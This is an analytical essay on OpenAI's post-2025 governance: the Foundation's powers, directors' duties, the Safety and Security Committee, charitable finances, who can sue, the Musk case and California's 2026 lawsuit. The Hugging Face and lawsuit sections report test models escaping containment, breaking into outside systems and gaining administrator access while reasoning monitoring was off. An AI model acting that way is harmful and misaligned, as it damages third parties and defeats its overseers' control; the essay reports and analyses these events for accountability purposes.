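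They are right about appointments, which only the Foundation can make. But according to Not For Private Gain, shareholders as well as the Foundation can remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months, or three people on a board of nine. The Foundation would choose the replacements, but they would know why their predecessors were removed. If the Foundation votes a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares must support it. If the Foundation had sold its stake, 67% would be enough. Selling would therefore leave its formal powers intact but make the directors it appoints easier to remove.

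Besides its veto over changes to OpenAI Group's mission, the Foundation can use its Class N stock to block sales of material assets and changes to the governance guidelines. It has no such veto over prices, products or lobbying. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N stock, though it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

### The balancing duty and its exception

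Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires a PBC's directors to balance competing interests, and this duty governs most decisions by OpenAI Group's board. The board decides how to weigh those interests (Claims Journal, 2026).

Section 365 also treats directors as having satisfied their duties if they informed themselves, had no personal interest in the outcome, and made a decision that at least some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. OpenAI Group's directors therefore owe members of the public no fiduciary duty under this section, despite the Charter's sentence.

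The mission-only rule replaces this balance for safety and security decisions, but according to Aguilar and Bracy, OpenAI Group's certificate does not define them. Deciding whether a model that understands dangerous biology is ready for release would plainly count. It is less clear whether the rule covers the safety team's budget, a military contract, or lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain criticizes the agreements for not explicitly including lobbying. OpenAI's managers will probably classify most decisions initially, and any they classify as commercial will go through the ordinary balancing test.

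The mission could also give directors a reason to consider money. OpenAI was valued at about $500 billion at the time of the restructuring. If a delay on safety grounds cut that value by 1%, the Foundation's stake would lose $1.3 billion, more than the Foundation pledged to give away in its first full year of grants. A director is not allowed to count that as a loss to a shareholder, but she could sincerely argue that humanity would lose the medical research the money might have paid for.

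The Foundation's warrant strengthens this temptation because it entitles the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI Group's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed where the public might need caution. But the memorandum bars directors from considering shareholders' finances "or any other interest" on safety issues, which, read strictly, also rules out considering the Foundation's own wealth.

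### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation holds its strongest direct power over OpenAI's models through its Safety and Security Committee. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and has the right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he may attend all OpenAI Group board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

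OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right or the 2024 board resolution setting out the committee's authority. The best evidence of how the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. As Not For Private Gain reported that September, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, which caused delays too, and that nobody had pushed back.

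This suggests that the committee does more than approve what it is shown. But Kolter's quoted testimony does not give the dates, lengths or reasons for the two delays. The committee is older than the restructuring, so the delays may have happened under the previous structure. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because a company might accept a two-week delay but fight a six-month one while a rival was launching. Similarly, nobody had seriously contested the old board's power to dismiss a chief executive until it dismissed Altman.

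The committee does have one practical advantage over the directors of 2023, because it can hold back a single model without removing anyone. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive are much less likely to resign over a two-month launch delay. A limited power that the committee can use several times a year may protect the public better than a larger one that could destroy the company.

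### What the nonprofit gave up financially

A simplified formula shows how the nonprofit's financial claim changed. Let V be OpenAI's total value and C the most that all the capped investors and employees could receive. Under the old structure, the nonprofit was entitled to V − C once V exceeded C, and to nothing below that. Its stake is now worth 0.26V. The two claims are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. OpenAI has never disclosed C, so the table uses an invented figure of $500 billion. With that figure, the claims are equal when V is about $676 billion.

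| OpenAI's value (V) | Old claim (V − C) | New claim (0.26V) |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The new claim is better than the old one if OpenAI has modest success, but worse if it has enormous success. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $500 billion or $5 trillion. The old claim would pay nothing in the first case and $4.5 trillion in the second, while the new one would pay $130 billion or $1.3 trillion. On average, the old claim is worth more if the chance of the larger outcome is above about 4%. Someone who thinks AI companies are wildly overvalued should therefore like the exchange, but someone who shares OpenAI's expectations for AGI should think the nonprofit gave up a great deal in the future where, without its claim,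 a few shareholders might own most of the gains.

The formula leaves out the equity stake of about 2% that the nonprofit reportedly had before, and it treats C as fixed. If press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year were correct, a C of $500 billion would reach about $1.24 trillion after five years, and the two claims would then be equal at a company value of about $1.68 trillion. That would make the exchange look considerably better for the nonprofit.

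When OpenAI issues new shares, however, it dilutes the Foundation's stake unless the Foundation receives enough of them. If new investors took a tenth of the enlarged company, the Foundation's 26% would become 23.4%, which would be worth $468 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion.

The warrant would add to the Foundation's stake at the top of the range, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares it covers. At $5 trillion, OpenAI would be worth about ten times what it was in October 2025, and the Foundation would need to own 90% of the company to match its old claim.

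The caps might have lowered OpenAI's value, since OpenAI could reasonably argue that investors would not have paid for its growth while the caps remained. But they could have lowered it by nearly half before the nonprofit was worse off for keeping them. With the same invented C, a company worth $1.02 trillion under the old rules would have given the nonprofit $520 billion, as much as a company worth $2 trillion gives it now.

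California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the old caps and the full terms of the warrant.

### A very rich charity

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By 31 December its assets had made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. These rights appear to be the warrant; if so, the filing gives a value for the warrant but not the number of shares it could bring.

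The stake's value has risen since then. Not For Private Gain put it at close to $200 billion in September 2026. In November OpenAI raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* on the Russian business site Sostav. An undiluted 26% of that would be $325 billion. The Foundation's stake is probably worth less, since OpenAI has issued shares to new investors, but its current percentage is not public.

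The OpenAI Foundation's grants started small. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the business took over most of the work. It gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

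The OpenAI Foundation's money goes mainly to medical research, what it calls AI resilience, and civil society. In September 2026 the Foundation announced work on public health data and AI forecasts for smallholder farmers. These are plausible ways to benefit people who will never own OpenAI shares. The Foundation pledged $25 billion in October 2025 but set no deadline. At $1 billion a year, spending that much would take until about 2050.

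Not For Private Gain considers this slow. A private foundation would have to pay out 5% a year, or $10 billion on assets of $200 billion. That rule does not apply to the Foundation, and most of its wealth is in shares of a company that isn't yet listed. A charity that had few staff until March 2026 could also easily waste $10 billion. But OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon. Altman said in 2026 that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is even roughly right, grants meant to prepare people for AGI will do much more good in the next few years than in the 2040s.

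The Foundation's grants may also cover expenses that OpenAI Group would otherwise have paid. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, which helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft are also founding partners, and appear to have paid with company funds. If OpenAI Group would have paid in the Foundation's place, the Foundation's contribution saved the Group's shareholders money and did nothing extra for workers.

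Even generous grants would meet only part of the Foundation's duty. Brian Mittendorf, who studies nonprofit accounting at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that an equally important issue is "whether the product they are developing is serving humanity as they envisioned". A foundation that gave away $10 billion a year while its company released dangerous models would fail in its mission.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

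The Foundation's directors supervise OpenAI Group, but most of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment after one year, counts nine out of 11. If the Foundation's board voted on whether to remove one of the nine from OpenAI Group's board, the other two directors would need the support of at least four of the nine.

Overlap between the two boards has some advantages. In 2023, the directors struggled to oversee a company whose chief executive controlled much of what they knew. Someone who sits on OpenAI Group's board hears about its plans directly, and two boards with the same members are unlikely to fight in public while employees choose sides. But a director who has already approved a launch as good for the business may find it hard to judge afresh whether it serves the mission. Annual training on fiduciary duties, which the agreements require, seems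 a weak remedy for this.

Business ties add to the problem. David Vélez and Robin Vince, whom OpenAI appointed to both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the 2025 agreements. It says that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. These ties don't prove that anyone made a bad decision, but they matter because most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, and the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests could compromise their judgment.

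The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. It met this requirement on 9 September 2026, seven weeks early, when the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and advises the US government on AI standards. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and attends OpenAI Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The memorandum refers to a "current" director, which might have meant someone already serving in October 2025, but even *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment meets the requirement.

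*OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum. That is true of the number, but Christiano is not an obvious choice for a company that wants a quiet committee. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The Foundation said that people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions" strengthen its governance. A member with his technical knowledge can notice when an answer from OpenAI's engineers is incomplete, which may be more useful than another vote.

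The committee still needs staff. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), they included heads of medical research and AI resilience, a finance chief and a director of operations. Not For Private Gain found no public sign of anyone employed to help the committee supervise OpenAI Group. The Foundation still had no chief executive in September.

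The directors could change this themselves. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and services it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee lacks staff, it is most likely because the directors haven't insisted on having them. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff and correctly described who does the research, but his answer leaves out the Foundation's duty to supervise, which the attorneys general bargained for.

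### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident tested the new structure because staff had made several safety decisions in the weeks before. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to one of OpenAI's evaluations, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a related server failure on 4 July, OpenAI made a repair and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on those evaluations.

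Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The evidence is fairly thin. Staff who cared only about the mission could still have misjudged the danger, and nothing public shows that anyone continued the tests to save money. The rule also governs directors' reasons, so it can do little about decisions that never reach a director. Employees made these decisions, apparently in the ordinary course of their work.

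The incident raises a different concern about the Safety and Security Committee, because Kolter's testimony was about delays before release and OpenAI was still testing these models internally. The committee's remit covers development as well as deployment, so it had the authority to ask how OpenAI contained unreleased models. It isn't publicly known whether the committee asked, or whether OpenAI told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation, which may require it to judge its own performance.

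The company's written safety policy was also out of date. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. The framework promised further safeguards before any model reached the "critical" level of capability, but OpenAI classified its Astra model as critical in cyber operations before adding them. The company had announced in August that it would update the framework, and had slowed some training in the meantime.

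OpenAI can point to a stronger response in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports OpenAI's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Accepting a competitive setback is better evidence of commitment than a promise, and an ordinary company might not have done it. But the statement, as reported, does not mention the committee. If managers chose the pause on their own, it reflects well on them but does not show that the nonprofit's control worked, and different managers might choose differently.

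Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), none of them party to the 2025 agreements, wrote to Altman on 3 August that the model had acted "without reasonable controls or oversight". Neither California nor Delaware signed the letter, but California's attorney general opened his own investigation.

### The missing annual report

An annual report could answer many of these questions. Delaware law requires a PBC to report to its shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years. The 2025 agreements go further by requiring OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. By early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring, there was no public sign of the first report. The agreements do not give a date, so OpenAI might argue that the report is due only after its first full financial year.

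In September, Not For Private Gain listed eight subjects that the report should cover, including how OpenAI defines a safety and security decision, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face incident, and whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock market listing. OpenAI could answer the first of these by publishing the relevant part of its contract with the Foundation. The company may have good reasons to keep some details of security incidents private, but those reasons would not apply to the dates of two delayed releases or the number of people who work for the committee.

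## Who can hold a lab to the duty?

If OpenAI Group never published its report on the mission, someone would have to sue to get one, and very few people have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. For charities, American law gives standing mainly to the state attorney general. A few others have a narrower right to sue, including the charity's own directors, some donors and, at OpenAI Group, large shareholders.

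### Why ordinary people can't sue

A court normally hears a complaint only from someone who has suffered a legal wrong of her own. A translator may lose work to ChatGPT, but ordinary competition is not a legal wrong. If she argues instead that OpenAI's directors betrayed its mission, anyone could make the same complaint, and courts leave such complaints to public officials.

There are good reasons for this rule. If one person in a million sued, OpenAI would face 8,000 lawsuits. A patient might ask one judge to order a model's release while the translator asked another to forbid it. The Foundation would spend charitable money on lawyers, and a settlement with one plaintiff would not bind the others. A single public plaintiff can settle the matter once for everyone.

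Courts make an exception for people with a "special interest" in a charity. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), trustees planned to close a home for poor elderly women in Washington, D.C. An appeals court let women who qualified for a place sue to stop the closure, because the eligible group was small and clearly defined, and closing the home would have ended what the charity offered them.

The exception helps least when a charity has promised to benefit everyone, because humanity is neither small nor clearly defined. If the Foundation had promised a clinic a grant and withheld it, the clinic might have a claim, but only to the grant. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models broke into, could sue for its own losses, but neither it nor the clinic could ask a court to decide whether OpenAI was benefiting humanity.

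### What attorneys general can do

An attorney general can demand documents from a charity and ask a court to recover its assets, block a transaction or remove its directors. Two attorneys general have clear authority over OpenAI's nonprofit: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters. California law gives Bonta ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, longer than a private plaintiff has.

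Members of the public can only ask California's attorney general to act. In April 2025 more than 50 nonprofits, foundations and labour groups petitioned him to investigate OpenAI and halt its restructuring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). Fred Blackwell, chief executive of the San Francisco Foundation, said in the foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* that over $300 billion in nonprofit assets was at stake. That figure was the value of the whole company, including the investors' share, so it overstates the charity's share.

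The petitioners got some of what they wanted, because OpenAI left the nonprofit in control. Bonta said in October that his office had "secured concessions that ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). But if the petitioners thought he had settled for too little, they had no right to take the matter further themselves.

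Bonta can also refuse to support someone else's lawsuit. When Elon Musk included him in a federal suit against OpenAI, Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from it (MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025)). He relied partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which limits federal lawsuits against states. His office later declined to join the suit, saying it did not see how Musk's action served California's public interest (Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025)).

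An attorney general can protect a purpose that serves humanity, but he chooses which cases to bring, and his office has much other work. California law also lets him authorise a private person to sue in the state's name. That could help if his office lacked staff, but not if he disagreed with the case.

### Directors who sue their colleagues

A charity's directors see its records and attend its meetings, so they may notice a breach years before any official does. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), most trustees of a California college wanted to turn it into a conventional medical school. The state's Supreme Court let three other trustees sue to stop the change, because the attorney general could not be expected to discover every breach.

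Other directors can respond to such a suit by voting the plaintiff off the board. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a director who loses her seat after filing may continue the suit, but the ruling does not protect her access to the board's papers.

OpenAI's directors might not be able to rely fully on these rulings, because their nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's Supreme Court decided in *Schoon v. Smith* (2008) that a director of an ordinary company could not sue on its behalf, since its shareholders already could. A charity has no shareholders, so a court might treat its directors differently.

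Few of the Foundation's directors are well placed to bring such a case, even if the law allows it. Most also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would often be challenging decisions they had helped to make. Only Paul Christiano and Zico Kolter, who sit on the Foundation's board alone, could object to a decision without having first approved it for the business. In a May 2026 letter to Bonta, the campaigners behind *OpenAI Report Card* argued that the structure lacks "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight".

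A director who sued would be enforcing the nonprofit's purpose on its behalf. She could ask a court to block an unfair sale of the nonprofit's shares, but she would have no authority from the people the sale would harm.

### Shareholders and the 2% rule

OpenAI Group's shareholders can also sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty under Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law. Together, the plaintiffs must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth.

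At the $1.25 trillion valuation of November 2026, 2% of OpenAI Group is worth $25 billion. The Foundation and the largest investors could meet that threshold, but nearly everyone else would need many partners. A stock market listing would cut the minimum to $2 million, so 100 people with $20,000 each could meet it together. They would still have to satisfy the usual conditions for suing on a company's behalf. These generally include having owned shares when the disputed decision was made, so a campaign group could not wait for a scandal and then buy shares in order to sue.

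A listing would therefore make the board much easier to sue, though not necessarily on humanity's behalf. Directors must also weigh shareholders' returns, so an investor could use the same section to argue that they had sacrificed too much profit for the mission. A plaintiff who thought the directors had neglected the public would have to overcome section 365's protection for informed, disinterested directors. Unless the company's certificate provides otherwise, a disinterested director who gets the balance wrong has not acted disloyally or in bad faith, which makes it hard to win damages from her personally.

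The threshold might not apply to every claim about safety. A shareholder could argue that the mission-only rule for safety and security decisions is not part of the balance that section 367 covers. No court has decided the point.

### How courts defer to directors

A plaintiff with standing must still overcome the business judgement rule. Courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the organisation. Unless the plaintiff rebuts this presumption, the judge will not consider whether the decision was right. The rule exists because judges know less than directors about running a company, and because directors would avoid worthwhile risks if courts could punish them for those that turned out badly.

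For example, suppose managers ask the board to release a model that can help diagnose rare diseases, but some safety staff want three more months of testing. The directors read reports from both sides, question both for an afternoon, and vote to release the model because patients need it. A court would defer to that decision, as it would if they had voted to wait because the risk was too high. A mission as broad as OpenAI's can support either vote, so it seldom gives a judge grounds to call one a breach.

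A lab can easily describe changes to its own organisation in the same way. In a letter to Bonta defending its plans, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "evolved its structure to pursue that mission" while competing with companies focused on private gain. If independent directors had studied the plans and sincerely believed the letter, a judge applying this rule would not choose between OpenAI's account and that of a critic who said the changes mostly helped investors.

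Courts examine a decision more closely when a director stands to gain from it personally. *OpenAI Report Card* cites evidence from Musk's lawsuit that Sam Altman holds over $2 billion in stakes across roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. About $1.7 billion of this is in Helion Energy, which has been in talks to sell OpenAI power. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, also runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. These interests do not prove wrongdoing, and a board can address them by leaving the decision to directors without a stake. If it did not, a judge might examine the price OpenAI agreed to pay for electricity more closely than a decision to release a dangerous model.

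Courts also defer less to a board's neglect than to its decisions. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the complaint suggested that the board had made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. A lab whose board never asked how staff contained dangerous models would be open to a similar claim. That claim would be harder to make against OpenAI, which has a system that includes a Safety and Security Committee. A plaintiff would probably need to show that directors saw warnings and ignored them, but the known warnings before the Hugging Face break-in reached staff.

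### Musk v. OpenAI

Donors have traditionally had little power to enforce a gift after making it. In *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation paid for nursing scholarships at a university that later closed its nursing school. Connecticut's Supreme Court refused to let the foundation sue, because it had not reserved a right to do so when it gave the money. Courts and legislatures in some other states have since given donors more power to enforce their gifts.

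Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, about 29% of what it raised in donations. He left in 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. He first sued in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a broader one in federal court in August. He argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business.

Musk asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI's restructuring before trial, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She thought it was a toss-up whether his emails with the founders had attached enforceable terms to his gifts, so he had not shown that he was likely to win. His standing raised much the same question, because a donor who gives without terms has little of his own to enforce. But she recognised that using a charity's money to fund an improper conversion would do serious and irreparable harm,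 and she offered an early trial.

In January 2026 the judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI let the charitable trust claim go to a jury. OpenAI had argued that Musk lacked standing because he had given much of his money through an intermediary, but she rejected this argument. Large donors often give through intermediaries, so the opposite ruling would have left many charities with one fewer person able to enforce their promises.

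Both sides wanted the attorneys general to act as well. Musk had tried to bring Bonta into the case, and three weeks before the trial OpenAI asked both states to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

Three claims reached trial in Oakland: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach through its investments. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the restructuring. He also wanted over $130 billion paid to the nonprofit, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), or $150 billion, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

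OpenAI replied that Musk's gifts came with no promise that it would remain a nonprofit. Its lawyers also said that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit arm, tried to control it, and left when he failed. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit business.

The jury never reached those arguments. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for about 90 minutes, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*). The cut-off dates for the three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The first two dates fall three and two years before he filed the federal case, and the third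 falls three years before he added Microsoft as a defendant in November 2024. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct as early as 2021.

The judge could have rejected the advisory verdict, but she adopted it at once and said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", but time limits protect people who have relied on an arrangement for years, as OpenAI's investors had. OpenAI's lawyer said the outcome confirmed that the case was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". A finding about when Musk knew something doesn't establish why he sued, or whether OpenAI breached a charitable trust.

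Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI has also appealed to that court, but over a separate claim about stolen trade secrets, so its appeal could not revive the charity case.

The time limit is a particular problem for a promise about AGI, because a donor may have to sue within three years of learning that a lab has taken on investors, when nobody can yet tell whether humanity will be worse off. Even if Musk had sued in time and won, the court would have enforced the terms on which OpenAI had received charitable gifts, without having to decide what benefits humanity.

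### California's lawsuit of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in the name of "the People of the State of California". The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. It calls the July attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days, "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removed protections from the models it was testing, missed signs that they had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Other agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

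OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

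IBTimes UK describes two claims. The first is that misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other people's systems violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Bonta wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of any profits it gained through misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

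If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts can count violations from misleading statements by the number of people affected, so the total could be far larger. The court orders would probably still matter more, since OpenAI would have to follow them in later tests.

The complaint's caption cites only the unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes. Its opening paragraphs mention neither charity law nor the 2025 agreements, and call OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" with the same responsibilities as "any business". Charity law could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, but the two claims described so far do not depend on it. At his press conference, Bonta compared OpenAI's testing to making a car or a toy (Barmann (2026), in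 *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

California could bring the same claims against a lab that had never been a charity. To win, the state does not need to prove that any director was disloyal to the mission, which would be difficult if staff made the important decisions. It also avoids the deference that courts give directors. On the nuisance claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A judge would have to weigh public benefit against public risk, as OpenAI's directors are supposed to do, without presuming that the directors had weighed them correctly.

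California's claims against OpenAI rest on laws that apply to every company, so a ruling either way won't clarify what the fiduciary duty to the mission means or whether OpenAI's directors breached it. The state's decision not to bring a charity claim doesn't show that one would have failed, and Bonta could still bring one because he reserved his rights in the 2025 memorandum.

An attorney general who sues the Foundation can also harm the public purpose he is supposed to protect. In a charity case, he would usually be trying to recover money for the charity. Here, any penalty against the Foundation comes out of charitable assets, and any large loss to OpenAI Group reduces the value of the Foundation's shares. It is reasonable to accept these losses in return for safer testing, but they leave the Foundation with less to spend on its charitable work.

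The Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI likewise names both organisations and relies on consumer-protection and common law. At least eight states had already sued over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He denied that the company had stonewalled. He said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents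 hacking a software platform*).

The court can look at what OpenAI handed over to decide whether it cooperated. The point about other labs is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, and it may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. It would be a much weaker defense to a claim about fiduciary duty, because a trustee who lends a child's money to her own business cannot excuse herself by showing that other trustees do it too.

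Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge in the case could order better monitoring of agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. The public might learn more than OpenAI has volunteered, but much of that account may stay private if the two sides settle early. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

### Two states and the whole world

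The attorneys general of California and Delaware have the clearest power to enforce a purpose that covers all of humanity, but they have good reason to think first of the voters who elect them. The two states have about 40 million residents, or one in every 200 people alive. When Bonta accepted OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, he promised to watch over its charitable mission and "the safety of all Californians", according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

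Those people also have a large financial interest in AI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A nurse in Nairobi could also be harmed if a model escapes, but she gets none of California's tax revenue and cannot vote against an attorney general who puts that revenue first.

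Defenders of the present system can reply that charity law has always relied on a public representative. Centuries ago, English attorneys general were already suing on behalf of charities' beneficiaries, who had not elected them. American states already supervise charities that work almost entirely abroad. The attorney general responsible for a charity that fights river blindness may have no voters who are at risk of the disease. He can still stop its directors from spending the money on themselves, because he does not need a mandate from its patients to enforce its purpose.

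This is a good answer when the breach is easy to recognise. If the Foundation's directors sold its shares cheaply to a friend, an honest official in either state could see the problem, and the nurse would want the same thing as the official's voters.

The comparison is weaker for decisions about risk. An attorney general's voters rarely gain when a river blindness charity fails its patients, but Californians may gain from a lab's fast release that exposes people elsewhere to danger. A charity that fails its patients also usually leaves them no worse off than if it had never existed, whereas a lab can harm people who never had anything to do with it. An attorney general enforcing a lab's purpose therefore has to decide how much risk other people should bear, and their own voters have a stake in that decision.

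Bonta's lawsuit is some evidence that local interests do not always win. He sued one of the state's most valuable companies, and his complaint covers attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. But he sued after the harm had occurred and under laws that protect Californians. Australia's government, whose data OpenAI's agents allegedly reached in June, could give him evidence or bring its own case under its own laws, but it could not make him enforce the mission.

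## Would another design serve humanity better?

OpenAI answers to two attorneys general for its mission because it began as a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, so its founders had to use company and trust law to create a guardian for its mission. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has no such guardian. Because the three companies sell similar products, comparing them is a rough test of whether a lab's legal form affects what it does.

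### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to choose some of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust is a purpose trust, which has an aim instead of beneficiaries, and it shares the company's aim. Like charity law, this structure avoids creating a duty to eight billion people.

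Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, joined in January 2026, Anthropic said that existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that trustees have no financial stake in it. Anthropic has since announced that Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, also joined. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi thinks the trustees look like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

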